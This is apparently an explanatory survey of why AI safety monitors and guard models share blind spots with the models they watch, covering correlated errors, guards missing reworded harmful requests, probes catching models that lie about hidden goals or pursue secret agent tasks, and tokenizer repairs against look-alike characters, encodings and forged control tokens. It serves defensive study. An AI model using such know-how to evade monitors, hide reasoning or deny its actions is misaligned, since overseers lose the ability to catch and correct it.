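Two models that share a tokenizer are more likely to share failures, but they won't always do so. They receive the same fragments of a misspelled word, and Tao and colleagues found that such models also lose accuracy at more similar rates. But two models can lose the same amount of accuracy on different sentences. And if the tokenizer preserves every character, one model may have learned to interpret fragments that the other hasn't.

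Similar training could have a broader effect, since it shapes how models interpret text of every kind. To measure how far models make the same mistakes, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had to separate shared mistakes from shared success. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement that one would expect from accuracy alone:

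κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the agreement between the two models on multiple-choice questions, and C is the agreement expected by chance. The definitions use the probability that each model gives to each option:

A = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_o p₁(o) p₂(o)

C = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × (1/N) Σ_x 1/(n_x − 1)

N is the number of questions, n_x is the number of options for question x, and the sums run over every question x and every option o. The two models assign probabilities p₁(o) and p₂(o) to option o, and m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities they assign to the right answers. The first term of C is the chance that two unrelated models both choose the right answer, and the second is the chance that they choose the same wrong one.

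Suppose two models each answer the same 100 four-option questions with complete certainty, and each gets 80 right. They are both right on 70 questions and both wrong on 10, and on 4 of those 10 they choose the same wrong option. A is 0.74, C is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 0.653, and κ is 0.25. κ is 0 when the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and its maximum is 1. An older measure, error consistency, counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so it would give a perfect score to two models that are always wrong in different ways.

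Goel and colleagues calculated κ for 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and harder questions seemed to explain little of it.

This matters for oversight because a judge tends to accept mistakes that it would make itself. In a second experiment, nine models judged whether 39 models had answered questions correctly, without seeing the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored only 41% and Llama 51%. The bias extended beyond model families, as all nine judges gave higher scores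 to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) supports the main finding. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on a leaderboard with 71 models, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more, but accuracy still predicted agreement after the researchers accounted for both.

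Newer results also suggest that models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and reports that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

None of this proves that similar training is the cause. The comparison with random choices assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, but exam writers deliberately include tempting ones. Two models could choose the same tempting answer without having learned from the same text. Similarly, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that when safeguards failed on the same cases, much of the overlap reflected how difficult each case was. Among pairs that didn't include a guard model, allowing for difficulty removed 71% of the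 association. Buying a guard from another developer won't help much with a case that is hard for every guard.

Monitors can also fail together because they rely on the same information. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that a misleading document could make the monitors that read it approve a fraudulent payment, while monitors that consulted other records were not misled.

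### Guards that miss what the model answers

Exam questions are only indirect evidence about monitoring. A guard is most useful when it catches harmful requests that the model would answer, since catching requests that the model would refuse anyway adds little. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the two kinds of catches separately.

Karne tested Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, on 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each in three wordings with the same aim. A request counted as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight attempts. The model answered 340 requests in one wording, 71 in another and 12 in the third. Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests, with each monitor's threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat messages.

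Four of the monitors were guards that read text, and the other three read Gemma's activations. Two of those three were probes, and the third, Latent Guard, compared a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. The middle columns show how many requests each monitor caught in the wording Gemma answered most often. The last column covers 344 requests that Gemma refused in one wording but answered in another. It counts those the monitor missed when Gemma answered.

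| Monitor | Caught, if Gemma refused | Caught, if Gemma answered | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that Gemma answered than on those it refused. The gap was small for gpt-oss-safeguard, a large OpenAI guard, but in another wording of the requests, the guard caught 78% of those Gemma refused and only 39% of those Gemma answered. This weakness is hard to see in ordinary test scores because Gemma answered only 60 of the 647 requests in the benchmarks' original wording, so a guard's overall score mostly reflects requests that Gemma would have refused anyway.

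Karne had two models grade the answers by whether they fulfilled the original request. For 297 of the 344 requests, both rated at least one answer harmful. Rewording can make a request harmless, in which case the model would be right to answer it, but these grades suggest that this didn't happen for most of the requests.

Tokenization doesn't explain these misses, because the requests were in ordinary English and the guards come from developers whose models use different tokenizers. Wording alone made the difference, which is evidence that models and monitors can share a weakness in judgment even when they receive every character intact.

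Qwen3Guard seems to have relied on some of the same clues as Gemma, although the text guards never received Gemma's activations. Karne measured how strongly each request registered as harmful inside Gemma, in standard deviations of the same measure for ordinary messages. Requests that Gemma refused averaged between 3.1 and 4.9, depending on the wording, and those it answered averaged between 1.2 and 1.5. For the 344 requests that Gemma refused in one wording and answered in another, the reading was 3.8 lower in the wording it answered. The same kind of reading inside Qwen3Guard fell by 2.1.

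To test this, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's activations while leaving the text alone. Adding the average difference in activations between two wordings raised the share of answered requests that the guard flagged from 26% to 100%. The share still reached 96% when Karne calculated the difference from harmless requests only, but a random change of the same size had no effect. The guard's verdict therefore depended heavily on style. Karne treats this as supporting evidence, not proof, because it comes from one guard and one kind of intervention.

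Combining monitors helped little. When either of two monitors could flag a request, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single monitor. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of ordinary messages, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when Karne allowed it the same false-positive rate. With the rate fixed at 1%, no such pair beat the best single monitor, and all seven monitors together missed 184 requests.

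Adding a monitor can make a group less effective, even though in Mahran's theory an added observer can never reduce what the group can tell apart. Each new monitor adds false alarms, and keeping the group's total at 1% requires stricter thresholds. The group benefits only if the new monitor catches enough requests that the others miss to make up for those the stricter thresholds let through. Here, 15 of the 21 possible pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than unrelated monitors would.

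Retraining worked better. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests in all three wordings and tested it on the rest. Of the test requests that Gemma had answered, the retrained guard caught 98%, while the original guard caught 24%. However, the retrained guard also flagged 16% of harmless requests written in a similar style. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data brought this down to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests that Gemma had answered. It also flagged 9% of harmless questions that contain an alarming word, up from 0.4% before retraining.

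Karne repeated the main measurements with a second model, Qwen3-32B, and found the same pattern. The study covers only single requests in English. Language models produced the rewordings, and people checked a sample of them.

### Guards that disagree

Guards often give different verdicts, which suggests that they don't all have the same weaknesses. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three 8-billion-parameter guards on about 308,000 English sentences from the web. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which has the same form as Goel and colleagues' measure. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

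| Pair of guards | Kappa |
|---|---|
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.604 |
| Llama Guard and MD-Judge | 0.340 |
| Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard | 0.301 |

Stranisci and colleagues call the first result substantial and the other two moderate. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the guards' lists of forbidden content. Llama Guard's list comes from Meta's usage policy. On sentences that older word filters had let through, more than two thirds of Llama Guard's alarms concerned intellectual property or privacy, while three quarters of MD-Judge's concerned toxic or demeaning language. Two guards can receive a sentence equally well and still disagree because their developers wanted them to catch different things.

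Agreement also depends on the material being judged. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that look up documents before they answer, found a kappa of 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the other pairs of safety judges. Llama Guard was in the pair that agreed most here, although it was the outlier among the three guards in the web audit.

When guards disagree, one may be raising a false alarm rather than catching harmful text that another missed. Two students reviewed 500 of the web sentences and would have kept 91% of the content that the guards flagged. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so the 91% isn't a general false-positive rate, but it suggests that many of the disagreements were about harmless text.

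Guards that often disagree can still share a bias. Among sentences that at least one older filter had flagged, all three guards flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. The rates were 38% and 22% for Llama Guard, 48% and 33% for MD-Judge, and 68% and 44% for Qwen3Guard. A company that requires two of these guards to agree before blocking a sentence would avoid some false alarms but might not remove this bias.

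Kappa is therefore a poor guide to choosing a second guard. It is more useful to measure the share of the first guard's dangerous misses that the second catches without adding too many false alarms. Karne's tests of pairs come closest to this.

### What a probe inherits and what it can add

A probe reads the activations of the model it monitors, so it shares that model's input format. The probe may fail on an odd spelling even when the model processes it well.

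David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a probe to detect malicious messages using Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of each message. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 97.4% of them. After the researchers added ordinary typos to each message, changing about three characters on average, it caught 85.4%. A model that compared the original and altered messages judged that the user's intent was still clear in about 95% of cases.

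The probe failed because it read activations at only one position. A typo greatly changed the activations at the affected token, even when the number of tokens stayed the same, but the change shrank to less than 15% of its original size within about ten more tokens. When David and colleagues added a short fixed text after each message and read the activations there, the loss fell from 12 percentage points to 0.6. Averaging over the last 16 positions gave a loss of 0.9 points, which rose to 4.5 when every second word contained a typo.

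A probe can add information that never appears in the text. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Researchers had trained only one to pursue the goal, so its denial was a lie and the other's was true. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same form. Mahran's proof shows that a monitor receiving identical text from both models must give them the same verdict, however capable it is. But the models' activations differed, and a probe scored the lie higher than the honest denial 99.5% of the time.

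The probe was tested on eight models with hidden goals. Guessing would rank a lie above an honest denial 50% of the time. The probe did so between 90.4% and 99.7% of the time on five of the models, 81% and 83% on two others, and only 63% on the last. The researchers also tried a simpler method, asking each model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This worked about as well, with a median of 91.3% over the eight models, compared with 90.8% for the probe. Useful information about the model was therefore available outside the text even without a probe.

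Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on AI agents that carried out a secret task alongside the one the user had requested. On one benchmark, their best probe ranked suspicious steps above innocent ones 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor. The gap was larger when the false alarm rate was limited to 1%, where one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen agent's suspicious steps than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model.

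The comparison somewhat favours the probe because the text monitors didn't receive the agent's reasoning or its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's messages), whereas the agent's activations could reflect both. Part of the probe's advantage may come from this extra information rather than from a better ability to detect deception. But text monitors may lack this information in practice too, and the probe costs far less to run.

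Earlier comparisons were less favourable to probes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized text monitors while using much less compute, but left open whether probes could detect anything that text monitors can't. Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiment with the two denials shows that they can, for at least one kind of deception. A previous team had found probes ineffective on seven of the same eight models, so Hollinsworth's result seems to depend on the probe's design and its training data of about 163,000 conversations.

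Probes probably succeeded here because a model that lies has internal information that contradicts its answer, and a probe can read it. Karne's probes caught less than a quarter of the harmful requests that Gemma answered, probably because Gemma barely represented those requests as harmful, which left little for a probe to find.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, to business customers and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model in some sense didn't believe it had the goal in that setting. An auditor who tested it only as a free customer would have missed the goal, which the model still pursued with business customers.

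Mahran's theory implies that, as with image encoders, a probe can prove that a model represents a difference, but a null result doesn't prove that the model doesn't represent it.

A model may also learn to change the activations the probe reads, as the models trained to hide secrets from probes did in the steganography experiments. Mahran proves that a model that controls one source of information can hide only what all the other sources miss, as long as someone compares the sources. An agent could write in its report that it never opened the café's budget, and training might have shaped its activations to match. But if a system log that the agent can't edit records that it opened the file, a reviewer who compares the log with the report will know that something is wrong.

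## Which repairs help models that read tokens, and what do they cost?

Developers can cover a blind spot by adding a monitor with different weaknesses. They can also clean text before a model receives it, flag text that looks odd, train models on words split into tokens in unusual ways, or stop users from imitating the special tokens that structure a conversation.

A repair can improve a test score and still leave a monitor reading different text from the model it watches, for example if software cleans only the monitor's copy of a message. It therefore matters whether each repair gives both the same text.

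### Standard forms for the same character

Unicode normalization is the mildest kind of cleaning. Altıntaş and colleagues describe three standard forms that tokenizers use, including NFC, which merges a letter and its accent into one code point where possible, and NFD, which separates them. Either one gives "café" a single encoding, so "The café is open." always has 17 code points after NFC and 18 after NFD. A tokenizer that applies neither form may learn two separate tokens for "é".

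NFKC also merges accents, and it replaces many stylistic variants of a character with the plain version, so "10²" becomes "102". Tokenizers differ in which form they apply, if any. A guard model whose tokenizer uses NFKC could therefore read "102" where the model it monitors reads "10²" in the same message.

Even NFC may lower a model's performance. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models whose tokenizers differed in a single setting. Adding NFC lowered the average score across 31 languages in all three pairs, and in two of them the drop was larger than the normal variation between training runs. The cause is unclear. Both models in a pair trained on the same number of tokens, but changing the tokenizer can alter how much text those tokens contain.

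### Comparing look-alike characters

None of these forms turns a Cyrillic "a" into a Latin one. For look-alikes there is a separate standard, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39. It defines a way to check whether two strings look the same. Software first puts the characters in the order in which a screen shows them, which matters for scripts such as Hebrew that run from right to left. Then it takes four steps:

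1. Separate letters from their accents (NFD).
2. Remove characters that normally show nothing on screen.
3. Replace each remaining character with the standard representative of the characters it resembles.
4. Apply NFD again.

The result is the string's skeleton, and two strings count as confusable if their skeletons match. "Café" has the same skeleton whether its "a" is Latin or Cyrillic. A keyword filter that compared skeletons would find the café owner's word, which an exact search misses.

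Skeletons are useful only for comparing text. The digit "1" and the small letter "l" share a representative, so "Table 11" becomes "Table ll". A model that received skeletons instead of the original text would lose many such distinctions. The Unicode Consortium says that skeletons are "not intended for display" and likens them to hashcodes, which are values computed only for comparison. Skeletons can also change between Unicode versions, so a company that stores them has to recompute them after each update.

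Even when used only to detect trouble, the method can flag too much. The Consortium designed it for identifiers such as web addresses, where a false match does little harm, and not for running text. If A resembles B and B resembles C, the method counts A as resembling C, although a reader might easily tell A and C apart. Many ordinary words also have a double in another script. "Scope", for example, looks the same in Cyrillic letters, so a program that flagged every word with a possible double would flag many harmless ones.

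### Text that needs its invisible characters

The second step of the comparison discards characters that some languages need. One Persian word means "a letter" when it contains an invisible character that keeps two letters from joining, and "names of" when it doesn't. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without the same character, and the "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" has an unacceptable shape in Sinhala without a related character. If a cleaner removed these characters, a model would receive the same text for both Persian words and could only guess from context which one the writer meant.

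The Consortium recommends allowing these characters in identifiers only between letters whose appearance they can change. This rule preserves ordinary spelling but still allows some lookalikes. In Tamil, most of the sequences it allows look like other strings.

Removing invisible characters can also damage emoji. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises customers to remove one family of these characters before text reaches a model. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* acknowledges that this turns some flag emoji into plain black flags, but considers the loss unimportant for most businesses. In some programming languages, removing characters can leave new invisible ones behind, so AWS advises repeating the removal until nothing changes. AWS also reports from its own tests that models and the software around them can interpret the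 same characters very differently.

### When to clean

Developers have to decide whether to clean the text a monitor trains on, the text it checks, or both. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) tried every combination with a classifier that detects AI-written English. The classifier reads tokens as guard models do, though it isn't a safety monitor. The cleaning program replaces look-alike characters on a list, simplifies quotation marks and dashes, removes accents and invisible characters, and tidies spaces.

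The team trained versions of the classifier on about 1.55 million texts, either cleaned or in their original form, and tested each version on a benchmark of 672,000 texts, many of them altered. The table shows the share of AI-written texts that each version caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Training texts | Texts at use | Caught, all texts | Caught, unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.5% | 95.4% |
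| Cleaned | Original | 79.5% | 95.3% |
| Original | Original | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| Original | Cleaned | 96.6% | 97.0% |

Cleaning texts before classifying them helped in both cases. The benefit came almost entirely from two of the twelve kinds of alteration, look-alike characters and invisible spaces. Without this step, a classifier trained on cleaned texts caught only 11.1% of texts with look-alikes and 1.1% of those with invisible spaces. Training on the original texts instead raised these figures to 85.8% and 73.8%. Adding the cleaning step raised both to 97.0%, the same as for unaltered texts, because the program had undone the alterations.

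Cleaning the training texts backfired for a related reason. The collection included many articles in several altered versions. Cleaning made some versions identical to the original, and the team's software discarded the duplicates. In a sample of 1,892 texts, only 1,223 remained. The classifier had fewer texts to learn from and no examples of look-alike characters or invisible spaces.

This matters most when the model is used on uncleaned text. When the text was cleaned at use, training on the original texts was better by only 2 points, and Mady and colleagues treat differences of that size as only a hint. Three training runs of the same version had differed by almost 11 points.

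Cleaning text when the model is used changed nothing on two other collections of English text, which contained no altered characters. It didn't help with paraphrased text either. The team tested no other languages, and a program that removes accents would be a poor choice for Polish, where accents distinguish words.

### Changes that nobody expected

A cleaner's success depends heavily on whether its developers foresaw the changes it has to undo. Khan and P (2026) measured this in *Antares-Smaug* with Laya, a small open model that reads a text and picks one option from a list, such as a sentiment label for a customer's message. Laya writes no text, so a wrong choice leaves no visible sign that anything went wrong.

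Khan and P wrote two cleaners. They based the first on a few kinds of alteration and froze its code before measuring any results on the others. They wrote the second knowing the whole list. Without a cleaner, the twelve kinds of Unicode change in the test that the first cleaner was not based on made one version of Laya lose, on average, 34.9% of its right answers. The loss was still 23.7% with the first cleaner, but only 1.5% with the second.

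The losses seem to come from the text being split into more tokens. Across 16 kinds of character change, the share of right answers lost rose closely with the growth in token count (rank correlation 0.96).

The 1.5% is a best case, much like the results of Baszta's restoration program. A company that faces new kinds of alteration should expect a rate closer to 23.7%. Khan and P also tried 34 changes of other kinds that the frozen cleaner was not based on. The average change succeeded on 18% of items, but an attacker who could try all 34 and keep the best would have succeeded on 84%.

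Neither cleaner measurably affected this version's accuracy on unaltered text. That is encouraging, but the items are synthetic and each requires only a choice among 3 to 12 labels, so the test would hardly detect damage to a single Persian word.

To give the monitor and the model the same cleaned text, it has to be cleaned once, before either receives it. Their tokenizers may still normalize it further or split it differently. The model also loses whatever the cleaner removed, so a company with Persian-speaking customers might prefer to clean only a copy for its keyword filter. But a monitor that reads only the cleaned copy can't tell whether the original contained hidden text, so at least one monitor would have to read the original.

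### Flagging text that breaks into small tokens

A cleaner has to know how to undo a change, whereas a filter can flag odd text without interpreting it. The one that *Broken-Token* proposed in October 2025 uses the average number of characters per token:

c(x) = |x| / |T(x)|

|x| is the number of characters in the text and |T(x)| is the number of tokens. The toy tokenizer cuts "lowest" into two tokens, for a ratio of 6/2 = 3, and the misspelling "lowist" into five, for a ratio of 6/5 = 1.2. A filter that flagged every ratio below 2 would pass "lowest" and flag "lowist".

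It would also flag the correctly spelled "newest", whose four tokens give a score of 1.5. Real tokenizers keep far more words whole, but they still split unusual names and technical terms into small pieces. A low score means only that the tokenizer has no long token for the string.

Over a whole message, such accidents tend to average out. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, a 613-character passage of English took 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. Encoding the passage with a simple cipher raised the count to 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The researchers then encoded 19,816 English prompts in five simple ways each and looked for the characters-per-token threshold that best separated the encoded prompts from the ordinary ones.

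| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

The accuracy figures make false alarms look rarer than they were, because the test contained about five encoded prompts for every ordinary one. The last column is a rough estimate from the results for single encodings. For each tokenizer, accuracy was identical on four of the five encodings, which suggests that the filter caught nearly all the prompts in those encodings and that the errors were ordinary prompts flagged by mistake. At a rate of 0.8%, a service receiving 10,000 ordinary messages a day would wrongly flag about 80. The real rate could be higher, because the researchers appear to have chosen the thresholds using the test prompts.

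Other languages cause a bigger problem because ordinary Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token, so the filter can't reliably distinguish it from encoded English. *Broken-Token* suggests also running the text through GPT-2's tokenizer, which often cuts a single Chinese character into several tokens, none of which is a complete character. When software converts each token back into text separately, it gets at least one symbol per token, so the pieces add up to more characters than the original. The three characters of a Chinese greeting, for instance, produce six tokens. If the total exceeds the original length, the filter treats the text as being in another script and doesn't apply the English threshold. *Broken-Token* doesn't include a test for encoded text in those scripts because the researchers found little evidence that such text works as an attack.

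An average over the whole message can also miss a short encoded passage in a long ordinary one. The researchers therefore propose checking a few tokens at a time, for example five. Short windows should catch more, but they probably also flag more names and product codes, because they contain less ordinary text to balance them. Isolated typos remain hard to catch. If one typo adds three tokens to a message of 450 characters and 100 tokens, the average falls only from 4.5 to about 4.4 characters per token.

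A threshold that suits one kind of text may also fail on another. Khan and P tested several other warning signs, such as low confidence in the answer, and set the threshold for each so that it raised false alarms on 5% of familiar items. The false-alarm rate for Laya's fine-tuned version rose to between 8% and 18% on an unfamiliar set of labels and in other languages.

*Broken-Token* also recommends using the filter to remove encoded text from training data. Given Mady and colleagues' results, developers should be careful about doing this for a monitor, which may need to learn from such text.

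Flagging leaves the message unchanged, so the monitor and the model still receive the same characters. But the score reflects only how one tokenizer splits them. Ideally, a filter should use the tokenizer of the model it protects, which adds almost no computation because the software has to tokenize the text anyway.

### What Amazon offers its customers

A company still has to decide what happens to a flagged message. Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters sold by AWS, can block certain content, including text with invisible characters. According to AWS, this option does not pass on a cleaned version of the message. The model therefore never receives anything the monitor rejected, but it also doesn't answer a user who only sent a Scottish flag emoji, which contains invisible characters. AWS tells customers to check their normal traffic for false positives first, and to clean the text instead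 if blocking causes too many.

*Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (AWS News, 2025) recommends three layers of defence against encoded text: checking the model's output, detecting attacks in prompts, and a strict option that blocks encodings altogether. The first layer fits Maskey and colleagues' finding that Llama Guard recognized harmful material much better after GPT-4o had decoded it. The strict option would also stop programmers from pasting in encoded data for ordinary reasons.

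The quality of the filters depends on the tier a customer chooses. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) describes a Standard tier that accounts for typing errors and supports up to 60 languages. The Classic tier supports only English, French and Spanish, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*. These are AWS's descriptions of its own product and aren't comparable with the measured results for the other repairs.

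In June 2026, AWS added a way to run the check for prompt attacks separately (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). A customer could use this to check a text after cleaning it, just before the model receives it, so that the filter and the model start from the same characters.

### Training on words cut in different ways

Besides cleaning and flagging text, developers can train a model to depend less on how a tokenizer splits it. The toy tokenizer always splits "lowest" into "low" and "est+end" (tokens 15 and 13). During training, software could sometimes split it into "lo", "w" and "est+end" instead (tokens 14, 2 and 13). The spelling and the vocabulary stay the same, and the model learns that different sequences of tokens can form the same word.

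Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a Llama model of about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. When trained only on the tokenizer's usual way of splitting text, the model answered 94.0% of the questions correctly with the usual splits but only 64.2% with random splits. A version trained on varied splits scored 96.2% with the usual splits and 95.6% with random ones.

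The researchers also searched for the most harmful cuts, which lowered accuracy to 6.1% for the model with ordinary training and to 69.6% for one with varied training. Random testing had therefore greatly understated the first model's weakness, and the second model still lost about a quarter of its accuracy in the worst case.

An earlier method for choosing the cuts splits a token into two known tokens, then splits one of those, and so on, so it can't produce some divisions. Suppose "re", "vol" and "ution" are all in the vocabulary but "revol" and "volution" are not. The method can't cut "revolution" into those three pieces, because either first split would require a token that isn't in the vocabulary. It also produces some cuts more often than others. Steger and colleagues wrote methods that can produce every division and choose more evenly among them, and models trained this way were generally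 more robust.

For a simplified model with one layer, they also proved a limit on how far a change of cuts can move the output:

γ = C√k

Here γ is the largest average change, k is the number of token edits, and C depends on the model's weights. Quadrupling the number of edits at most doubles the limit. An attacker controls k, but training can reduce C. Consistent with this, the researchers found that varied training brought the internal representations of words split in different ways closer together. The proof doesn't cover full-sized models.

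Varied training takes extra work during training but none when the model is in use. Software has to generate the cuts (ten for each of 10,000 examples in the main experiment), and shorter tokens make each example longer. Adding varied cuts only to worked examples in the prompt takes less work, but it helped much less. With ten such examples, a larger Llama model's accuracy on randomly cut questions about letters rose from 70.3% to about 82%, and the gains on general questions were mostly small.

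All of these tests used fairly small models and short questions with fixed answers. They also changed only how the text was split into tokens, whereas a typo or a look-alike character changes the text as well.

Training on altered characters has had mixed results. When Khan and P added 761 examples with character changes to Laya's training data, the share of right answers lost to unfamiliar Unicode changes fell by only about 4 percentage points, from roughly 35%. Mady and colleagues' classifier learned much more from its original texts, perhaps because it was trained on far more of them. But more examples can make a monitor too specialized. When Mady's team used about six times as much training data from the benchmark with altered texts, the catch rate rose by half a point on that benchmark but fell by 3.4 points on another collection.

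Neither kind of training changes the input text, and training only the main model would widen the gap between it and its guard model.

### Keeping control tokens apart from users' text

The last repair addresses the difference between real and fake message boundaries, which tokenizers normally erase. A chat model receives the whole conversation as a single sequence of numbers. Special control tokens mark where each message begins, who wrote it, and which parts are results from tools such as a search engine. Each control token also has a written form, which the developers of open models publish. If someone types that form into a message, the tokenizer normally converts it into the same number that the application uses. The model then can't tell a real boundary from one that a user or the writer of a web page made up.

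When a tokenizer turns the written form of a control token into the real control token, the model can't tell whether a user typed it or the application inserted it. Training on more examples can't restore this difference, because it is missing from the model's input. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) restores it by changing the tokenizer. The text of every message goes through a copy of the tokenizer that has no link between written forms and control tokens, and the application inserts the real control tokens directly as numbers. If a user types the written form, it reaches the model as ordinary text.

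The tokenizers of all 256 popular open chat models tested had the problem. Developers usually recommend a setting that makes the tokenizer ignore special tokens in messages, but 56.6% of the tokenizers remained exposed even with it. The setting covers only tokens that a model's developers have labelled as special, and many hadn't labelled the ones for tool results and reasoning. Among the Qwen tokenizers, 84.7% remained exposed, while none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI did.

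The repair barely affects performance on ordinary text. It left the tokens unchanged for every ordinary prompt in the test, and the average accuracy of five models was 88.9%, against 89.1% without it. It also preserves text that mentions the markers for innocent reasons, such as a programmer's log file. On 200 questions about such text, the models answered 8.5% correctly with standard tokenization and 59.9% with the repair. Deleting the markers, as some filters do, lowered the score to 2.2%.

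The repair gave little protection when the models had only a simple task description to follow. They obeyed 99.9% of false user messages before the repair and 92.8% after it. The repair gave false boundaries different token numbers from real ones, but the models had not learned to ignore text that looked like a boundary.

The repair helped much more when the models were also told whom to trust. With an added instruction to treat the user's text only as data, the repair lowered the rate from 98.3% to 50.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 99.0% to 23.3% for Ministral-3-8B. Even without the instruction, it made false tool results less effective, lowering the average rate from 33.1% to 7.4%, though nearly all of that drop came from one of the two models tested.

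In one case the repair made models more likely to obey false system messages, which imitate the application's own standing instructions. Models obeyed them 46.9% of the time before the repair and 68.0% after. After the repair, no real boundary separates the false instruction from the rest of the user's message, and some of the models were more likely to follow it there.

Other researchers have trained models to represent instructions and data differently from the start. Yang and colleagues tested one such model and found that it obeyed almost none of the false messages, with or without their repair. But it answered only 74.7% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 86.1% for a similar model without that training.

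The repair removes nothing from a message, so a monitor and the main model can both read it in full. But the repair protects only the model whose tokenizer has it. A guard model has its own control tokens, and text that the main model's tokenizer treats as ordinary may contain the written form of one of them. Developers would have to repair the guard's tokenizer too, especially since guards read other models' transcripts, where written control tokens can appear without anyone intending harm.

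## Would reading bytes remove the blind spots?

Developers can also do without a tokenizer. A byte-level model reads the raw bytes of a text, so a typo can't split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. That should reduce fragmentation, but many other blind spots have little to do with tokens.

### Bytes in, bytes out

UTF-8 stores "lowest" as six bytes, one per letter, and the misspelling "lowist" changes one of them. Relative to the word's length, the edit distance is 1/6, compared with 2 for the toy tokenizer.

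The drawback of reading bytes is that the input becomes much longer. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle, 2026) reports an average of 4.75 bytes per token for English web text split by Llama 3's tokenizer. A model that processes every byte separately therefore needs nearly five times as many steps for the same text. Standard attention compares each position with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length and is more than 20 times as large.

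Many recent designs reduce this cost by grouping bytes inside the model. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, describe one such model, released in December 2025. It works in five steps:

1. Look up a vector for each byte.
2. Pass these vectors through a small network, so that each byte's vector reflects the bytes before it.
3. Decide where each group of bytes ends.
4. Send the vector of each group's last byte to a large network, which does most of the computation.
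5. Combine the results with the vectors of the single bytes, and use a second small network to predict the next byte.

For the third step, Bolmo compares each byte's vector with the next one:

p = ½ (1 − cos(a, b))

Here a and b are the two vectors after a learned adjustment. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so p runs from 0 to 1. If p exceeds a threshold, the group ends. Looking one byte ahead lets the model end a group after "flower" in "flowerbed" but not in "flowers". When Bolmo generates text, the next byte doesn't exist yet, so it predicts each byte together with whether a group ends there.

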